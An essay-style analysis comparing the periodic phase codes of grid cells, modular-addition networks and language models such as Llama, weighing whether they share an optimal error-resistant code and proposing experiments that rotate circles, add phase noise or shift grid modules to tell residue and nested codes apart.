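Designers can give a network any periods they like. A stronger claim is that brains and trained networks arrive at the same code on their own because it is the best one available. The closest to a defense of this claim comes from He and Wu, who argue that a learned rule works on inputs of any length only if its memory looks the same from every place, and that a finite memory can look that way only if it consists of cycles. They cite grid modules, networks trained on modular addition and the number circles of language models as examples.

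The networks fit this argument only loosely. He and Wu's controller generalizes because it has no access to the phases of its clocks. A network that adds modulo 113 and Llama also use cycles, but they compute their answers directly from the phases.

### Four premises

The claim that brains and networks share one optimal code needs four premises:

1. Both represent a value by several phases at once.
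2. Both update every phase by the same shift of the value.
3. Both combine phases to cover a longer range than any single phase could.
4. Both ended up with this code because it resists errors.

| Premise | Networks with a prime modulus | Language models | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several phases | Yes | Yes, plus a separate measure of size | Yes |
| Same shift for every phase | Yes, in a single pass | Probably, in the few models studied | Yes, during movement |
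| Longer range from combining phases | Only if each phase is read imprecisely | No | Possible, not shown |
| Selected for resisting errors | No evidence | No evidence | Possible, not shown |

The case for a common shift is strongest in grid cells. Klukas, Lewis and Fiete (2020), in *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells*, write the update of one module as

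dφ/dt = A × dx/dt

where φ stands for the module's two phases, x is the position, and the matrix A converts the animal's velocity into a change of phase. A does not depend on x, so a given movement changes the phases by the same amount everywhere. Nothing in the equation requires x to be a place, either. To track another quantity, the brain would need only a new A for each module and could leave the grid circuit as it is. Klukas and colleagues cite grid-like responses to the direction of gaze, to the focus of attention and to two varying features of cartoon birds. Llama likewise reuses its circles for months, days and hours.

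The two codes may also shift in a similar way. Conjunctive cells combine a phase with a direction of movement, and many of the Llama neurons that Feucht and colleagues traced combine a starting hour with a number of hours to add. But conjunctive cells move the phase a little at a time, while Llama makes the whole shift in one layer.

The claim that combining periods extends the range fails for language models, since Llama's longest period already covers as much as the others could together. In a network with a prime modulus, one circle is enough to tell all the whole numbers apart. Only grid modules could gain a long range from combining phases, and the gain would be small in the one rat with four clearly measured modules, because the ratios between its grid spacings were so close to whole numbers.

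*Grokking Can Be Steered* compares two versions of the same Fourier solution to addition modulo 31. After standard training, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong training signal, the computation spread over about 254 neurons, and the network was more robust to random deletion of neurons. But the concentrated version was slightly more accurate on new pairs (99.8% compared with 97.6%) and learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

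Standard training thus produced the less robust version. The outgoing weights were spread almost evenly over the neurons while the network had only memorized its training pairs, and became concentrated as it learned to generalize. This shows that a network can learn the Fourier solution even when training doesn't favor robustness in general. Training may still favor robustness to phase errors, since they are a different kind of damage from losing neurons.

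### Where the periods come from and how the codes run

The three systems get their periods from different sources. In small networks, the periods depend largely on the random starting weights. In language models, they follow the decimal system. Grid modules seem to form before the animal starts exploring. He and Wu cite a study by Guardamagna and colleagues (2026), who found toroidal activity in the entorhinal cortex of ten-day-old rat pups, whose eyes were still closed. Some pups already had three modules. Learning about space therefore can't have created the tori, although evolution could have shaped the circuit that produces them. Khona and colleagues' model of development shows that distinct spacings could also arise without selection for any code.

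Another difference is that grid cells can't fire at a negative rate, whereas values in a transformer's residual stream can be negative. In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, the non-negativity constraint is why waves have to combine into lattices, and lattices into separate modules. Without that constraint, a circle in the residual stream needs only two coordinates and no additional frequencies. ReLU neurons can't have negative outputs, and in small networks they do contain low multiples of their main frequency. The closest counterpart to a grid module is therefore a group of hidden neurons that share a frequency and differ in phase, rather than a circle in the embedding.

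Grid cells also have to keep their phases accurate for minutes, while a transformer computes and reads its phases within one pass through its layers. He and Wu's simulated clocks show that keeping phases accurate is difficult when the activity in a ring can rest anywhere. These clocks slipped in 0.5% of steps without noise and in 12% with strong noise. When each ring had a fixed number of resting places, the clocks did not slip in 32,000 steps at the same noise level.

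A language model gets similar protection from writing its answers down. Choosing the token "63" turns an approximate phase into an exact number, and the next step starts from the stored embedding of that number. An error can still produce the wrong token, but small phase errors do not build up from one written number to the next. A rat's position is continuous, so rounding it like this would lose resolution. The need to correct errors during a long walk could therefore plausibly explain redundancy in grid cells, but not in a transformer that adds two numbers once.

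### Periods inherited from decimal text

The main rival explanation is that language models have regular periods because people write and use numbers in base 10. Fu and colleagues describe the similarity among models as convergent evolution, like the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and cephalopods. They attribute it to shared training data and shared ways of dividing numbers into tokens. Rats have neither, so the similarity among language models is no evidence that a rat's brain should resemble them.

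This explanation accounts well for the periods 2, 5 and 10, especially since models trained on sums in base 15 developed readable residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. It also fits how gradually the periods appear. When Fu and colleagues trained on ordinary text, the spikes and the readable residues grew smoothly together, without the sudden improvement typical of small networks that learn modular addition.

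But written digits can't be the only source of the decimal periods. If a tokenizer has one token for each number up to 999, the token for 47 doesn't directly show that the number ends in 7, and writing these numbers in base 12 would only rename the tokens. Their decimal periods must come from people's habits, such as rounding to tens, or from longer numbers, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three digits.

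Researchers could separate these two influences by rewriting only the longer numbers in another base. If the periods of the short numbers stayed at 2, 5 and 10, the main cause would be how people use numbers. If they changed, the cause would be how the tokenizer splits long numbers.

The explanation doesn't account for the circles in networks trained modulo 113, where decimal notation plays no part. It also explains where a language model gets its periods but not why the model adds by combining phases, since a model could learn circles from text and still add in some other way.

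### Turning one circle

Turning only one circle would test how a code combines its phases. In a residue number system with no spare residues, even a small step on one circle leads to a different valid number, which can be far away, as when changing only the residue modulo 7 turned 40 into 55. In a nested code, the answer should shift by an amount that depends on the circle's period. A code that corrects errors should give the same answer until the turn becomes too large.

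The score formula for modular addition gives exact predictions for two of the codes. The table shows how far the highest-scoring answer is from the right one after half a turn of a single circle, assuming all circles have equal weight. The decimal code uses Llama's six periods, with the numbers 0 to 99 as possible answers, and the other code uses the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network.

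| Period turned in the decimal code | Error | Period turned in the code modulo 113 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 39 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.8 | 48 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.2 | 24 |
| 50 | 20 | 8.1 | 13 |
| 100 | 40 | | |

Turning a circle in the decimal code never causes an error of more than half that circle's period, but in the code modulo 113, turning a circle with a period of less than 3 can move the answer by 48, where the largest possible error is 56. Turning the circle with period 8.1 leaves the right answer almost tied with the wrong one. A turn of less than 90° doesn't change the answer in either code, so a small turn would not distinguish them.

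So far, researchers have run only parts of this test. Feucht and colleagues steered Llama by setting several circles to the phases of one target number, so the circles they changed were always consistent with one another. When they silenced the two neurons with period 2, the answers shifted towards neighbouring numbers, as the first row predicts. The same tools could set one circle to a phase that conflicts with the rest. That circle would have to keep its natural size, because a circle enlarged tenfold, as in their steering experiment, could override the others because of its size alone.

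### Adding noise to every circle

Researchers could also add random phase errors of the same typical size to every circle and record which wrong answers appear first. Under the same assumptions as the table, the first errors in the decimal code would include answers off by 2 or 4 as well as by 20 or 40. In the code modulo 113, the first errors would include answers off by 22 or 33, but almost never answers off by 1. Grid cells should always show small errors, because position is continuous, and should also show occasional jumps once the noise exceeds what the code can correct.

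The pattern of errors would show which circles a model relies on, but not why it has them, because redundancy protects against noise even if it arose by accident from the text. To test whether training selects for error correction, researchers would have to add the noise during training. If it does, networks trained with more phase noise should develop more circles, or frequencies that separate the answers better. If the random starting weights or the text determine the periods, the noise should have little effect on them.

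Existing results don't settle whether the two codes are the same solution. Nanda and colleagues trained their dropout networks without weight decay, and Kymn and colleagues themselves chose the periods of the networks they tested with noise.

### Changing the number of neurons

In Dorrell and Whittington's calculations, place cells are a better code than grid modules when there are more neurons than positions, even for path integration. If trained networks follow the same principle, widening a network should make it switch from several periodic groups to one neuron or direction per value. If they instead learn circles because addition is simple in terms of waves, widening should not cause this switch.

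Results from existing networks favour the second outcome. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 MLP neurons for 113 numbers and still used circles. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the first layer had 256 neurons for 31 numbers, and every learning rule that led to generalization produced the Fourier solution. When the researchers widened the layer to 2,048 neurons, standard training used the equivalent of only 332, too few for one neuron per pair of numbers modulo 31, although the layer had room for all 961 pairs. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions for only 1,000 single-token numbers, but it also has to represent everything else in the text, so it is hard to say whether dimensions are scarce.

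These results don't refute the theory of grid cells, because the theory assumes the code already has a matrix for each movement. Such a matrix can update a place code by passing activity from each cell to its neighbour. A network that receives two numbers as inputs has no such matrix and must learn to combine the numbers.

A fairer test would use a recurrent network with non-negative activity and a separate matrix for each step around a ring of, say, 31 positions. Researchers would vary the number of neurons from well below 31 to well above it. Dorrell and Whittington have computed the best codes for few neurons and for many, but a training experiment would show whether gradient descent finds them and whether the change from one to the other is sudden.

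### Storing values without adding them

A related test is to remove addition from the task. If regular periods exist to make updates easy, a system that only stores values should not have them. If they come from the statistics of the data instead, they should remain. Dorrell and Whittington found that a solution with scattered fields was best only without path integration, which supports the first prediction for idealized neurons.

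For a trained network, the test would be to store numbers in a narrow layer, add noise and recover them. The numbers should all be equally unrelated to one another, because a network that stores numbers from ordinary text could acquire circles from word statistics alone, as word embeddings do for months. If regular circles still appeared, that would count against the idea that addition is necessary for them.

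Even a network that learns to add may not develop regular periods, as in Fu and colleagues' models whose sums never wrapped round. The absence of regular periods therefore doesn't show that a network can't shift its values, so the test should compare storage and addition on the same numbers, with sums that wrap round.

In the brain, the hippocampus is important for storing memories of places, while grid cells track movement. He and Wu cite recordings that Eliav and colleagues made from bats flying through a 200 m tunnel. A place cell had 4.9 fields on average in each flight direction, at irregular intervals. The theory predicts this kind of code for storage without path integration. Eliav and colleagues found the irregular intervals inconsistent with a strong periodic input from grid cells, which is a problem for any account in which place cells simply read out grid phases.

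He and Wu explain how place fields could be irregular even though each module is periodic. If a place cell can fire when only some of its modules match, different subsets of modules will match at different places. But they acknowledge that this does not explain the sizes of the fields, which can differ twentyfold within a single cell.

### Going beyond the longest period

A nested code should become ambiguous beyond its longest period, and a residue code only beyond the least common multiple of its periods. The copying transformer that Guo and colleagues trained had a longest period of 13, but its accuracy didn't drop sharply until just past 5,005, the least common multiple. This is clear evidence that a trained network can combine residues when its designers give it coprime periods, but not that a network would learn such periods without being given them.

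The same test can't distinguish the two codes in Llama, because its longest known period and the least common multiple of its known periods are both 100, and other information about size lets Llama add past 100. A modified test would remove the circle with period 100 and as much of that other information as possible. The longest remaining period would be 50, but the circles with periods 20 and 50 together repeat only after 100. If Llama combines them as residues, it should still distinguish 30 from 80, which are at opposite points on the circle with period 20. If it relies on the circle with the longest period for a number's rough value, it should confuse 30 with 80.

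He and Wu predict that the brain's exact memory for sequences fails where the phases of all the relevant grid modules repeat. They expect damage to the ventral part of the medial entorhinal cortex, where the modules with the longest periods lie, to shorten the range of that memory most. If the number of cells set the limit instead, they argue, dorsal damage should do the most harm because it removes the most grid cells.

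This experiment would not separate a residue code from a nested one, because removing the longest period also shortens the range of a nested code. The prediction for residues also depends on the periods being whole numbers without common factors. With cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps, losing the cycle of 11 cuts the range from 2,310 to 210, while losing the cycle of 2 cuts it only to 1,155. In the rat with spacings of about 97.5, 65, 48.75 and 39 cm, losing any one module would reduce redundancy but leave the exact range at 195 cm, because the other three still realign only at that distance.

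The locations of the errors would be more informative than their number. Under a residue code, the errors should cluster at distances from the correct value where all the remaining phases nearly repeat, and those distances should change when researchers silence a different module.

He and Wu also predict that weakening the inhibition that keeps place fields sharp would shorten the range, because place cells would tolerate mismatched modules. They have tested this only in their model. When the place cells tolerated one mismatched module, the machine still gave the usual output on all 131 inputs that stayed within the shorter range.

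They also predict that the brain's activity at two positions in a long sequence should be unusually similar when they are one period apart. This similarity would be evidence for a periodic code, but a nested code and a residue code would both produce it.

Klukas and colleagues' model suggests a test that doesn't require any damage. M modules have 2M phases, and for a quantity with N dimensions, the range in each dimension grows exponentially with 2M − N. Adding a dimension should therefore shorten the range in the others. People or animals that track more dimensions with the same grid cells should start to confuse distant values over a smaller range. To rule out a general effect of difficulty, researchers would have to show that the confused values have similar phases.

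### Shifting one grid module

Shifting the phase of one grid module in an animal is the counterpart of rotating one circle in a network. Researchers could stimulate the module to shift its phase, then measure where the animal appears to think it is. They would have to infer this from place cells or from behaviour, such as the direction in which the animal sets off for home, because a position decoded from the grid cells themselves would depend on the choice of decoder.

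Suppose the rat with four modules is on a straight 150 cm track and stimulation shifts the module with a 48.75 cm period by half a cycle. A reader that weights all four phases equally would place the rat about 76 cm from its true position. A nested reader, which starts with the longest period and refines the estimate step by step, would place it 39 cm away. After a shift of a quarter of a cycle, both readers would place the rat within a few centimetres of its true position. If place cells did not respond to the module, neither shift would have any effect.

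No experiment has yet shifted a single module in this controlled way. Changing the environment comes closest. Modules then shift by different amounts and place cells switch to an unrelated pattern, which fits the idea that place cells depend on the relative phases of the modules. But a different room also looks, smells and feels different to the animal, and any of those cues could make the place cells change. Stimulation in an unchanged room, preferably in darkness, would remove this ambiguity.
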